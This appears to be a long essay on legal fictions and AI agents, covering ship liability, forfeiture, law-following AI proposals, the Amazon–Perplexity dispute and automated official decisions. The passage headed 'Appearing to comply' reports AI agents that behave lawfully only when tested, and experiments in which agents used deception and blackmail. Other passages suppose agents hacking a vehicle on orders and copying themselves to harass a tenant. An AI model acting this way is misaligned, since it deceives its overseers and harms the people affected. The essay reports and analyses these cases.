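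American judges went furthest in treating things as wrongdoers. In July 1863 the British steamship *China*, leaving New York for Liverpool, hit and sank the brig *Kentucky*. New York law required foreign ships to take a local pilot or pay the pilot's fee anyway, and the pilot's gross mismanagement alone caused the collision. The *China*'s owners argued that nothing could be more unjust than making people pay for an act the law had compelled.

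In *The China* (1868), the US Supreme Court nevertheless held the ship liable. Justice Swayne wrote that a collision gives the victim a maritime lien, a claim on the ship that remains even if the ship is sold. This liability came from medieval sea law and did not depend on whether the pilot was the owner's servant. Swayne also gave practical reasons. The pilot worked for the ship's benefit and the owner paid him, and a claim against the pilot alone would often be "a mere delusion", because the worse the accident, the less likely he was to be able to pay for it.

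A later case shows how much depended on the choice of defendant. The French steamship *Bretagne* struck a pier in New York harbour, and the pier's owner sued the shipping company in an ordinary action. In *Homer Ramsdell Transportation Company v. La Compagnie Générale Transatlantique* (1901), the US Supreme Court held that a shipowner was not liable in such an action for injuries caused only by a compulsory pilot. An owner could therefore lose a ship in one court and owe nothing in another for the same kind of mistake under the same state's pilotage laws.

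In pilot cases, English courts held that the ship was not liable if its owner was not liable for the pilot's actions. Corcione (2013), in *Bring the vessel to court*, describes the United States as almost alone in still treating the ship as a legal person.

### Two claims over one fire

The House of Lords rejected the fiction in *The Indian Grace (No 2)*, decided in October 1997 and reported in 1998. According to Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *Republic of India v India Steamship Co Ltd* (1997), the ship was carrying munitions from Sweden to India when fire broke out in one of its holds. The crew threw part of the cargo overboard, and the Indian government alleged that heat had damaged the rest.

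The Indian government first sued the shipping company in India over the missing items and won about £7,200. It also began an action *in rem* in England over the whole cargo, for about £2.6 million. Both figures come from Casemine's case summary, *Republic of India and Others v. India Steamship Company Ltd*. A British statute bars anyone who has won a judgment abroad from suing again in Britain on the same cause of action "between the same parties". The government argued that the parties were different, because it had sued a company in India and a ship in England.

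The Lords held that the shipping company was the real defendant in both cases. The statute existed to stop people fighting the same dispute twice, and the fiction that the ship was the defendant would have let them do so by renaming the defendant. The fiction was also hard to take literally because the English writ had been served on a sister ship, which had not carried the cargo or caught fire. The fiction had once helped the Admiralty court survive, but the court's existence had long been secure.

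The decision did not remove the practical advantages of arresting a ship. Lord Wilberforce had already said that *in rem* simply described those advantages, a remark the UK Supreme Court quoted in *Argentum Exploration Ltd v Republic of South Africa* (2024). Cremean defends part of the older view. A maritime lien can bind a ship whose new owner had nothing to do with the collision, which is difficult to explain if every action against a ship is really against its present owner. Cremean therefore accepts that the ship's personality is a fiction but insists that liability attached to the ship is real. The objection is strong for liens, but the dispute over the munitions did not depend on one.

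### Guilty property

American governments also confiscate property connected with crime by bringing cases against the property itself. In *The Palmyra* (1827), a case about an armed ship accused of piracy, the US Supreme Court held that the government did not have to convict the owner first. Justice Joseph Story reasoned that the offence attached primarily to the thing. On this view, an owner's innocence may be no defence, because the case is against the property.

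The court examined the basis for this reasoning in *Austin v. United States* (1993). Richard Austin had sold two grams of cocaine to an undercover buyer, and after his conviction the federal government sought to take his mobile home and his car repair shop. The government argued that the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines did not apply to a civil case against property. The court unanimously disagreed, finding that such forfeitures served at least partly to punish the owner, and that even the old fiction rested on the idea that the owner had been negligent in letting others misuse the property. The ban therefore applied, but the court left lower courts to decide when a forfeiture was excessive.

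*Austin* limited the size of the penalty but did not protect innocent owners. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), Detroit police caught John Bennis with a prostitute in a car he owned jointly with his wife, Tina. A Michigan court declared the car a public nuisance and ordered it forfeited. Tina Bennis argued that she had not known what her husband would do with it. The trial judge could have given her part of the proceeds but declined. The couple had another car, and they had paid only $600 for this one, so little would remain after costs.

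The US Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture, five to four. Chief Justice Rehnquist relied on a long line of cases in which owners had lost property because of what others did with it. The majority also thought forfeiture deterred misuse, and cited an older argument that courts should not have to investigate whether an apparently innocent owner had colluded with the offender. Justice Kennedy, dissenting, accepted the rule for ships, whose owners might be half a world away, but saw no reason to extend it automatically to the family car. In 2000 Congress gave innocent owners a defence in most federal forfeiture cases, but the reform did not change state laws such as Michigan's.

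### What the fictions made easier, and what they missed

The best argument for these fictions is that they provided a remedy without proof of a guilty mind. The owners of the *Kentucky* had to show that the *China* was at fault, but they did not have to prove wrongdoing by the *China*'s owners or pursue them across the Atlantic. An inquest jury could act while the facts were fresh, at no cost to the dead person's family. Someone injured by an AI agent might welcome a similar shortcut, since software has no intent in the ordinary sense and its developer may be in another country.

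This shortcut can make a blameless owner bear the loss. That is easier to defend for a shipowner, who earns money from voyages, knows the local pilotage rules and can insure against collisions. Tina Bennis earned nothing from her husband's offence and could have done little to prevent it. Likewise, making an AI agent's owner bear the loss would be more reasonable for a company running a fleet of delivery robots than for someone whose household assistant was hijacked by a stranger.

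The value of the thing may also limit what the victim can recover. Corcione notes that if a ship's owners do not appear in court, the claimant gets only what the ship sells for, after creditors with better claims are paid. Under the original sea law, an owner escaped all liability if the ship was lost. Swayne's objection to relying on the pilot applies here too, because the worst collisions are the most likely to sink both ships. With software, the limit could be close to zero. A court can sell a robotaxi, but a company loses almost nothing when one copy of an AI agent is seized if it has another.

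A court that treats a thing as the wrongdoer may also never examine the human decision that led to the harm. At Sonning that decision was to put passengers between an engine and heavy goods, and at the London and Birmingham Railway it was to keep a dangerous employee. Jurors noticed both decisions, but the law of deodands gave them no proper way to act on them. A judge who declared an AI agent the wrongdoer could similarly order its deletion without asking who had skipped a test or chosen a riskier setting, and the company could make the same choice with its replacement.

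## Judging an AI agent as if it were human, or giving it duties of its own

An AI agent can break the law only if some law applies to it, whereas an inquest jury could condemn a cart without finding that it had broken any law. The law imposes duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons. Cullen O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, compares telling AIs to follow the law with telling cows or rocks to follow it, since no law applies to them either.

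O'Keefe, the director of research at the Institute for Law & AI, calls this the law-grounding problem. A company that wants its agent to refuse illegal orders faces it in practice, because the company must first decide which of the agent's acts would be illegal. He describes two solutions. Under the Fictive Approach, an AI agent has broken the law if a human who did the same thing would have broken it. Saying that an AI violated the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, is then shorthand for a claim about an imaginary human. Under the Actual Approach, the law places duties on the agent itself, so the same statement can be literally true, as it can be of a human price-fixer.

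Legislators have tended to judge an AI's conduct by comparing it with a human's. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, collects several examples. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered harm from conduct by an AI model that would be a crime if a human committed it. A Rhode Island bill of 2025 refers to what "an adult human of sound mind" would be liable for. A draft European code of practice defined "lawlessness" in a model by the duties of "similarly situated persons". These texts use the comparison to decide when a company must pay for harm or assess a risk, and none of them places a duty on the AI itself.

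### The case for pretending

O'Keefe gives three reasons why someone might prefer the Fictive Approach. It is easy to adopt because it doesn't require making AI agents legal persons or inventing a new category for them. It also matches ordinary speech, since people who say that a chatbot infringed copyright probably already mean something like this. And lawyers reason similarly about immunity. The King may be immune from prosecution, but we can still call his acts lawful or unlawful by asking what would follow if he had no immunity.

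The approach is easy to write into a statute but may be harder for a court to apply, because many acts are lawful only for some people. If an AI agent prescribes a drug, whether a human would have broken the law by doing the same depends on whether the imagined human has a medical licence. The European draft's "similarly situated" is an attempt to specify the imagined human's circumstances, and Rhode Island's "of sound mind" specifies one small part of them. A drafter who specifies enough about this human will have made most of the decisions that the approach was meant to avoid.

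Ordinary speech is weaker support because it shows only that listeners understand the claim. People also say that a dog stole a sausage, without concluding that the law of theft should cover dogs.

The comparison with the King is the most useful of the three. It shows that we can sensibly describe conduct as unlawful even when no court could punish it. But it proves less than it seems to, because someone judging the King's conduct has to ignore only his immunity and can leave every other fact about him unchanged. With an AI agent, what it knew, what it wanted and whether it was one agent or several may all be in doubt.

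### Things no human could do

O'Keefe's main objection is that AI agents may act in ways no human could. He thinks they might soon read dozens of books a day and remember them perfectly, deal with hundreds of people at once, erase their own memories, and copy themselves and delegate work to the copies. Jurors would then have to decide whether something no human could have done would have been illegal if a human had done it. He thinks this would at best require unusual skill with analogies and would more likely fail.

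One reply is that courts already reason about things that do not exist. In negligence cases they ask what a reasonable person would have done, and in *East End Dwellings* the judges had to treat a block of flats as rebuilt when it had not been. But the reasonable person has an ordinary body and mind, so jurors can draw on their own experience.

The reply works for some of the abilities on O'Keefe's list. A juror can decide what someone who remembered every safety notice ought to have known, because perfect memory means that the imaginary human knew more. Erasing a memory resembles shredding a file. A company with a call centre already deals with hundreds of people at once, though its staff are humans whose conduct a court can examine one by one. Copying is harder because many rules depend on how many people acted, and it isn't obvious how many actors a copied agent counts as.

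Suppose a property company tells its AI agent to persuade a tenant to move out early. The agent makes 1,000 copies of itself, and each copy sends the tenant one polite and truthful message within the same hour. Suppose also that a statute forbids repeatedly sending someone messages that the sender knows, or ought to know, will cause distress, but allows a single message. Under the Fictive Approach, a court must ask what the equivalent human did.

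| The human equivalent | Likely result under the statute |
|---|---|
| One person sends 1,000 messages | Unlawful, because the messages are repeated |
| 1,000 strangers each happen to send one message | Lawful, because nobody has sent a second message |
| One organiser recruits 1,000 people who know the plan | Each message is lawful alone; the result depends on whether the statute covers joint campaigns |
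| One organiser uses 1,000 assistants who do not know about one another | The organiser is probably the real sender, so unlawful |

The test does not settle which row to choose. The court could look at how the copies worked, such as whether they shared a memory or whether the original agent had information about how many there were. But the tenant received 1,000 messages in an hour either way, and the statute exists to prevent that. A court that looked only for one human who had sent two messages would take the pretence as literally as Justice Holmes did in the poisoned pool case.

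Suppose instead that 1,000 tenants of the same landlord each ask their own copy of the same AI model to send him one complaint. The copies are still identical, but the comparison with 1,000 separate people is now clearly right, because 1,000 people each decided to complain. In the property company's case, one client gave one instruction. Counting independent human instructions instead of copies gives a sensible answer in both cases, at least while humans are giving the instructions.

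The Actual Approach would not have settled the matter either, because a court that placed the duty on the AI itself would still have to decide whether 1,000 copies were one duty-bearer or 1,000. O'Keefe lists this among the doctrines the law may need to develop. He argues that a court could at least address the question directly, whereas the Fictive Approach encourages it to look for a human equivalent and miss the differences. That is a good reason to prefer open reasoning, but a court using the Fictive Approach can also consult the purpose of the rule, as the UK Supreme Court did in *Fowler*. The example shows that the Fictive Approach can be indeterminate, but not that it is incoherent.

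A court could also judge an AI without comparing it to an imaginary human or giving it any duties. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) describes a proposal to call an AI's conduct unreasonable if its injury rate is higher than the combined rate for all humans and AIs doing the same thing. A court can apply this test even to a system that resembles no human, but only if someone has collected the injury figures.

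### Laws that only an AI could break

O'Keefe also objects that the Fictive Approach cannot apply to laws written only for AI. Suppose a statute requires every AI agent to register each copy it makes. A human cannot break this rule, so asking whether a human would have broken it is useless.

He is right as a matter of logic, but a legislature writing a new rule does not need the pretence. It can require the company to run only agents that register their copies. The Fictive Approach is most useful for the many older laws that legislators wrote for people and will not rewrite soon. A country could use it for theft and fraud and still write separate rules about copying. O'Keefe concedes that it may be possible to overcome the conceptual difficulties, and claims only that the Actual Approach is better in some cases.

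O'Keefe also argues from employer liability. An employer is usually liable for an employee's conduct only if the employee has committed a wrong, so a court that wanted to treat an AI's user like an employer would need the AI to have broken a duty. O'Keefe accepts that the pretence could cover this too, but he thinks the Actual Approach makes that extra change unnecessary.

### Agents that refuse illegal orders

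The Actual Approach is part of law-following AI, a larger proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues. They want AI agents to refuse illegal orders and to avoid illegal means when carrying out lawful ones. They call an agent that obeys its user or owner regardless of the law an "AI henchman".

Their strongest case concerns governments. In one scenario, a president orders a team of AI agents to kill an election candidate, and the agents hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. A human soldier would have a duty to disobey that order, even if the president were immune from prosecution. An obedient AI agent would have no such duty and would not be deterred by prison. Liability after the event is also a weak safeguard, because immunity often protects officials and the state.

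The four authors propose a new category, the legal actor, to give agents duties. An entity is a legal actor if the law treats its acts as its own and imposes duties on it, whether or not it has any rights. Some object that an AI is only a tool, and we blame the stabber rather than the knife. The authors reply that if a knife could detect that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

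The knife example is persuasive about what we should want from knives. It is less persuasive about where to put the duty, because a legislature could get the same result by requiring manufacturers to sell only knives that retract. Much of the proposal in fact consists of duties on people and companies. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, summarises them:

- Those who build and use agents would have to take reasonable care that the agents follow the law, and could not knowingly use agents that do not.
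- Companies could face damages or civil penalties after an agent's unlawful act.
- In high-risk uses, especially in government, an agent would need a certificate of legal compliance before anyone deployed it. In other settings, disclosure or public testing might be enough.
- The law could treat contracts or official acts as void if an agent produced them unlawfully.

Each of these duties requires a standard for what counts as illegal conduct by an agent, and the Fictive Approach could supply that standard for most existing crimes. Someone could therefore support law-following AI without accepting that an AI agent is itself a legal actor. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that if agents had no duties of their own, people could create actors with real power and no legal obligations, and so escape duties that would bind a human assistant. A strict duty on the developer or user would also close much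 of that gap.

The proposal also requires agents that understand the law. When it was written, the evidence was mixed. GPT-4 applied legal rules to facts correctly 82.2 per cent of the time on the LegalBench test, but language models recalled the rules correctly only 59.2 per cent of the time. According to the workshop proceedings, OpenAI's o3 model later earned several A+ grades in law school exams in spring 2025, where a 2022 model had managed no better than a B. Knowledge of the law is unlikely to be the main obstacle now.

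### Appearing to comply

Hernandez Delgado, an independent researcher, thinks the legal half of the proposal is feasible but doubts the technical half. An agent may know the law and still not follow it. Training rewards an agent for behaving lawfully while someone is checking, and a capable agent may learn to recognise the checks. Hernandez Delgado calls the result "performative compliance" and cites experiments at Anthropic in which agents resorted to deception and blackmail without being told to, often despite explicit prohibitions. A certificate based on tests would then show only how the agent behaves when tested, and a company might use it to escape liability for an agent that behaved differently in use. Hernandez Delgado suggests a benchmark to detect agents whose compliance depends on context, training that makes lawful conduct part of the model's picture of itself, and continued monitoring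 after release.

This criticism is a strong objection to any claim that it is easier to make an AI follow the law than to make it follow human values. It does not affect the other argument for law, which is about legitimacy. Elected legislatures make laws, and courts can settle disputes about their meaning, while a company's list of values has no such backing. O'Keefe and colleagues also accept that agents will not follow the law by default.

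Another difficulty is whether an agent should follow a law's wording or its purpose. An agent that follows only the wording may find the nearest permitted way to cause the same harm, as the property company's agent did with its single messages. If it follows the purpose, it must judge what the rule is for, and Hernandez Delgado argues that this brings back the disputes about values that law was supposed to avoid. As one answer, the workshop participants discussed having the agent predict what a court would decide. But in *Vermilion* the tribunals and courts disagreed about a single share option, and an agent may have to act before any court has considered the point.

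### What the workshop left unsettled

More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at Cambridge in August 2025. According to the proceedings, published in May 2026, they generally received it favourably but agreed little on the details.

Some participants thought ordinary liability could control private companies, because a company that pays for its agents' wrongs has a reason to prevent them. Others doubted this because insurers will pay many of the claims. Liability then improves safety only if insurers can price the risks or reduce them, and insurers do not seem to have done either in cybersecurity. Few participants disputed that liability would deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials, so the case for designing agents to follow the law is stronger for government agents.

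The participants also discussed whether agents should obey every law rigorously. People resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws, and a legislature may have passed a strict rule on the assumption that officials would seldom enforce it. Juries similarly softened the theft laws by undervaluing stolen goods to spare thieves from hanging. An agent that refused every technically unlawful request would remove this kind of leniency, though a refusal is much milder than a hanging and could draw attention to a bad law. The proceedings suggest that perfect obedience is probably the wrong standard, at least for many laws, but the participants did not settle how an agent should decide when to obey. They also did not agree on the standard of care for an agent or on whether it makes sense to attribute mental states to one.

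Critics also repeatedly objected that calling an AI the lawbreaker might draw attention away from its developers. O'Keefe and colleagues had already replied that calling the AI an actor describes more accurately what developers do, which is to create and direct a new kind of actor. Whether that reply works will depend on what other legal claims are available, as it did with deodands. A duty on the AI is less likely to protect its developer if the developer has a separate duty that an injured person can enforce.

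*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a legal fiction designed to avoid the problem. A court would examine an AI's goals, predictions and safety features as if they were signs of intention, foresight and care, and use them to decide which developer, deployer or user was at fault. The AI itself would have no duties of its own.

### Precedents for duties without rights

The law often gives rights or protection to those who have few duties, such as young children, but it rarely gives duties to those who have few rights. Hernandez Delgado suggests that Spanish law already provides a model in its *entidades sin personalidad jurídica*, entities without legal personality. They include investment funds, pension funds and the communities of owners in blocks of flats. Each has a tax number, and claimants can sue it and regulators can fine it in its own name. British authorised unit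 trusts, a type of investment fund, are similar. On this model, an AI agent could have a human representative and a separate pot of money to pay damages, and a regulator could withdraw the agent's permission to operate.

These entities show that a legal system can place duties on something it does not call a person, but not that an entity can have duties without any rights. A fund that holds its own assets and can take part in lawsuits already has something very close to rights. Humans also carry out all of the fund's duties. When a regulator fines a fund, its manager reads the letter and changes the policy. The proposal for AI agents removes that human from the decision, so the precedent helps with organising payment and supervision but does little to show whether software can obey.

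The clearest precedent for duties without rights is slavery. In ancient Rome, a master could let an enslaved person manage a fund called a *peculium* and do business with it. Mukherjee and Chang explain that creditors could then sue the master. He owed the full amount if he had ordered the transaction, but no more than the fund was worth if the transaction simply arose from managing it. These rules mainly made the master pay, so they resemble a company's liability for its software more than a duty on the software.

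In the United States, the authorities prosecuted enslaved people for crimes while the law denied them rights. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge this history in a footnote and reject it as a model. It shows that a legal system can, for a long time, impose duties on those to whom it gives no rights, but not that such a system is just or would work for software. Enslaved people could understand a rule and suffer a punishment because they were human beings, and the law wronged them by refusing to recognise their humanity. Whether AI agents have the relevant capacities is disputed.

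The footnote adds that if AI agents become important in the economy, people may want to give them rights as well as duties, whatever the original plan was. Some workshop participants argued that duties alone would be unworkable from the start, because a fair hearing might require a lawyer, an appeal and the right to raise a defence. The proceedings accept this point but suggest that agents could still have far fewer rights than most legal persons. However, an agent with duties and a right of appeal would seem to be a limited kind of legal person, which the idea of the legal actor was meant to avoid.

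### Personhood, for and against

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, would go further for some future systems. They start from most legal systems' distinction between subjects, which have rights and duties, and objects, which have neither. They accept that courts may be able to handle today's copyright and liability disputes while treating AI as an object. But they expect more serious trouble when people try to marry companion robots, free them or leave them money. Courts that kept treating such robots as objects might reach contradictory decisions.

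Alexander and colleagues distinguish two kinds of legal person. A company is a fictional person, which the law creates and can abolish. A human being is a person whom the law recognises but does not create, and has what the United Nations calls a legal identity, normally recorded at birth. Legal identity brings basic rights such as life, due process and freedom from slavery. They argue for giving suitably advanced and distinct AI systems legal identity rather than the fictional personhood of companies.

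If such a system really had interests of its own, this would be more honest than a fiction, because its protection would not depend on whether its personhood was useful to others. For ordinary commercial agents, it would create very serious problems. A company that deletes an agent at the end of a task could be violating its right to life. The restriction to distinct individuals also raises the problem of the 1,000 copies again, because a registrar would have to decide how many certificates to issue.

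Idaho and Utah, by contrast, have statutes that prevent AI from being granted personhood, passed in 2022 and 2024 respectively and cited by Mukherjee and Chang. The statutes don't affect the Fictive Approach, because a court that compares an agent's act with a human's gives the agent no legal status. It is less clear whether they prevent an agent from being made a legal actor. Supporters could say that an entity with duties and no rights is not a person. A judge who accepted the usual division between subjects and objects might answer that anything with a legal duty is a subject, and the supporters' argument would weaken with each procedural right the agent received.

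### Whose visit is it?

A dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity has tested what happens when a court neither imagines a human in the agent's place nor gives the agent duties of its own. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an agent called the Assistant that can shop on Amazon from a customer's account. Amazon sued in November 2025. According to Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), lawyers who advise retailers, Amazon won a preliminary injunction that would have temporarily barred the Assistant from its site. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) dates the order to March 2026.

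Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal hacking statute that applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. It also had a helpful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in that case that a website could shut out another company even if users had willingly given that company their passwords.

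At the hearing in June 2026, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. He said that much of the case depended on "the proper analogy", according to a report carried by Stockopedia. Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in an address at the checkout. Amazon replied that Perplexity itself had said the Assistant behaved like an efficient human shopper.

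Under the Fictive Approach, Amazon's comparison could have decided the case. A human shopper who kept using a customer's account after Amazon had told her to stop would be a person accessing Amazon's computers, and *Power Ventures* suggests that the customer's permission would not protect her from liability.

The Ninth Circuit reasoned differently and set the injunction aside on 4 August 2026. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's view that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges concluded that it was the user who accessed Amazon. EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, notes that this made the AI's intent irrelevant.

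The court called the Assistant a tool, but Perplexity could still have been the one using it, since "whoever" includes companies. The judges rejected that possibility because receiving screenshots and sending back instructions was not, by itself, entering Amazon's computers. The Assistant takes the screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions. According to the technical account that the court accepted, those servers never contact Amazon's directly. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) therefore describes the ruling as confined to the facts presented.

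The judges treated the visit as the customer's own, so there was no second visitor who needed permission. Their decision therefore did not establish that a customer can extend her permission to an agent that Amazon has banned. The judges added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now sue the customers instead. The judges had read the statute narrowly partly because they worried that Amazon's theory might expose ordinary users to criminal liability. They also left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's actions under other laws, such as tort law.

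On 10 September the appeals court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to stop the Assistant (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). By 21 September Amazon had filed an amended complaint. According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. If Amazon can prove that those servers entered its computers, the Assistant could still be a tool, but Perplexity might be the one using it.

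## Rules that need someone to exercise discretion

Calling an AI agent a tool may settle who acted, but some rules also depend on how someone made up their mind. Discretion is the authority to choose among several lawful outcomes based on reasons. For example, people who pay Australian tax late owe interest on it, but section 8AAG of the Taxation Administration Act lets the Commissioner of Taxation cancel some or all of that interest. The Commissioner may do so if, for example, the taxpayer did not cause the delay and took reasonable steps to limit it, if "special circumstances" would make cancelling the interest fair and reasonable, or if it is "otherwise appropriate". The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) sets out the section in full.

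Calculating interest on unpaid tax requires no discretion, because applying the rate to the unpaid amount for a number of days gives one correct answer. Deciding whether to cancel the interest is discretionary, because two careful officials could disagree and both act lawfully. But an outcome isn't discretionary just because it could have gone either way. An official who cancels one taxpayer's interest and refuses to cancel another's because the second file arrived just before lunch has not chosen for a reason, and neither has a program that gives different answers each time it reads the same file.

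Parliament could have replaced section 8AAG with a list of accepted excuses, but any list would leave out someone with a good excuse that nobody had thought of. Discretion also lets taxpayers explain themselves to an official who can change the result. If the official refuses, the taxpayer, a superior or a judge can ask for reasons. The section therefore depends on someone who can read an unusual story, decide how much it matters and defend the decision afterwards.

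### The minister's computer

Section 495A of Australia's Migration Act treats a computer program's decision as the minister's own. Parliament added it in 2001, according to LSJ's *Computer says no automated decision making and administrative law*, and dozens of other federal statutes now let computers make decisions.

The clause is broad. In 2012 a senator asked what authority the government had to rely on a program in SkillSelect, its system for inviting people to apply for skilled visas. The reply, in Parliament of Australia's *Question Taken on Notice* (2012), was that the minister may use programs under the minister's control for any purpose for which the minister "may, or must" make a decision. That includes discretionary decisions ("may") as well as fixed tests ("must").

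This fiction is useful for some purposes. An applicant knows whose decision to challenge, and the government can't disown a refusal on the grounds that no human made it. But the clause only establishes whose decision it is. It does not make anyone consider the applicant's reasons, and a program that compares a form with a checklist won't consider them either.

iTnews' *Gov asked to explain automated decision plans in migration, biosecurity* reports that an Australian parliamentary committee asked the home affairs minister, Clare O'Neil, to assure it that a planned migration tool would not completely automate discretionary decisions. The committee warned that automation could "operate as a fetter on discretionary power" by applying preset criteria inflexibly. Lawyers say that officials fetter their discretion when they commit themselves in advance to a rule and stop listening. The objection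 is to inflexibility, so it also applies to a human official who has privately decided to refuse every late applicant.

### A letter nobody meant to send

Joseph Pintarich filed four years of tax returns late. In November 2014 the Australian tax office told him that he owed A$1,156,787.72, of which about $335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest. The official handling the request, Mr Celantano, spoke to both men in early December and noted that Pintarich would pay the tax in full while the office considered whether to cancel the interest.

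Celantano then typed details into a computer system that produced letters from templates. The resulting letter, dated 8 December, said "We agree to accept a lump sum payment of $839,115.43" by 30 January, and described this "payout figure" as including interest. That was about $318,000 less than Pintarich owed. Celantano did not read the letter before the system sent it, and later could not explain how the sentence about interest had got into it. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time.

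The tax office continued to treat the interest as undecided. In May 2015 it refused to cancel any of it, in August it said the letter had been "issued in error", and in May 2016 it cancelled only a very small part. Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power to cancel interest in December 2014 and could not use it again.

Two of the three judges ruled against Pintarich. They agreed that the letter, read naturally, meant the lump sum would settle the whole debt. But they held that a decision to cancel interest requires "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as some outward expression of it. Celantano had reached a conclusion about when Pintarich should pay but none about cancelling the interest. He wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to cancel so much and had not yet weighed the request, so the letter did not reflect an actual decision to cancel it.

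The majority took their definition from an earlier case about a refugee tribunal. A tribunal member had signed a decision before new evidence arrived, and the judges had to decide whether it was already final. Nobody doubted that the member had thought about the decision. Justice Kerr, dissenting in Pintarich's case, accepted the definition as a fair description of how people usually decide, but thought it was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". Government departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk.

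Kerr would have asked whether the letter came out of the tax office's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. Celantano had the authority to cancel the interest, had the request before him, and meant to send Pintarich a letter. Kerr thought that if Celantano had dictated a letter and signed a mistyped version without reading it, the office could not later have claimed there was no decision. Similarly, a court order is still an order even if it doesn't express what the judge intended.

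Kerr has the better argument about reliance. On the majority's approach, someone who receives an official letter cannot tell whether it contains a decision, because that depends on what an official was thinking, and usually only the official can give evidence of that. One reason for giving discretion to a person is that others can ask that person to explain the decision, but here Celantano's honest answers helped the tax office avoid being bound by its own letter. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair but thought such cases unlikely to arise often. Kerr doubted that they would be rare, given how much work officials and computers now share.

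His approach carries a risk for public revenue, since a software fault could appear to forgive thousands of debts overnight. But an agency could still argue that the letter was a decision made invalid by a serious legal error, and ask to make the decision again. The tax office chose not to argue this. That argument would have let the judges consider what had gone wrong, instead of only whether Celantano had gone through any mental process.

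If courts applied the majority's definition to every statute, a refusal produced entirely by software would not be a decision either, and the person refused might have nothing to appeal against. A deeming provision like section 495A avoids this by treating the software's output as a decision without requiring a mental process.

### Germany's line around discretion

Section 35a of Germany's federal administrative procedure act, reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows a fully automated official decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion (*Ermessen*) nor a margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*). Discretion here means a choice about what to do once the legal conditions are met. A margin of assessment is freedom in judging whether a loosely worded condition is met, as when examiners decide whether a candidate's answer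 is good enough.

The approaches give different results for a letter like Pintarich's. The table assumes that each country has a power like section 8AAG.

| Approach | Is the accidental letter a decision? | Who has to weigh the taxpayer's reasons? |
|---|---|---|
| A clause like section 495A | Yes, if the program was making decisions for the minister | Nobody, unless the program can |
| The majority in Pintarich's case | No | An official |
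| Justice Kerr | Yes, though possibly an invalid one | An official should, but the letter counts even if nobody did |
| Section 35a | The law forbids leaving this choice to a machine; what happens to a letter sent anyway is a separate question | An official |

Only the German rule prevents the problem, because it bars software from making the discretionary choice. Lawyers can also often apply it by reading the statute, where "may" usually signals discretion and "must" does not. But the rule is only a rough guide to how much harm automation can do. It stops software from waiving a five-euro late fee, yet lets a legislature automate a decision that costs someone their whole income, provided the test is fixed.

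### Moving the line

Germany's federal and state governments want to loosen the rule. In December 2025 they agreed on the *Föderale Modernisierungsagenda*, a programme of more than 200 measures to modernise the state. They intend to make it easier to use AI in administrative procedures by the end of 2027. The federal government is to create a rule that allows AI unless a statute forbids it, which would reverse the present requirement for a specific permission. The programme names section 35a as one of the provisions affected. The passage does not mention discretion, so section 35a's restriction on automating discretionary decisions might remain.

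The change had not come by the summer of 2026. A federal bill to cut red tape, Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (2026), amended the administrative procedure act but did not change section 35a in the version introduced in January. Parliament passed the bill in May. The government planned to put another bill on administrative procedure before the cabinet in the last quarter of the year, according to Bundesregierung's *Erster Fortschrittsbericht zur Föderalen Modernisierungsagenda* (2026). The government also has a bill to increase the use of AI in migration offices, which Bundestag's *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung* (2026) announced on 1 October.

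Bavaria's parliament has gone further, passing a law that in principle lets AI make discretionary decisions across the whole administration, the Bayerische Staatszeitung reports. Florian Herrmann, the minister in charge, suggested starting with subsidies, public procurement, admission of traders to markets and simple building permits. He argued that AI would base decisions on broader knowledge, and that human officials also make decisions that fail in court. Johannes Becher of the Greens called the law a blank cheque. He had no objection to AI in standard procedures but wanted humans to decide cases that need experience and a delicate touch. Horst Arnold, a Social Democrat, predicted a flood of lawsuits that would only move the bureaucracy into the courts.

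Austria used to require a human to approve every formal decision by a public authority. *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 23 September 2026 the lower house of parliament voted to let authorities issue written decisions automatically, using either rules or AI. The upper house still had to agree, which was expected to be a formality. Alexander Pröll, the state secretary for digitalisation, gave fee notices and general subsidies as examples, many of which involve little or no discretion. *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (APA-OTS, 2026) reports that the bill also lets authorities pay some benefits before anyone applies, modelled on Austria's existing family allowance.

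### Permits that nobody granted

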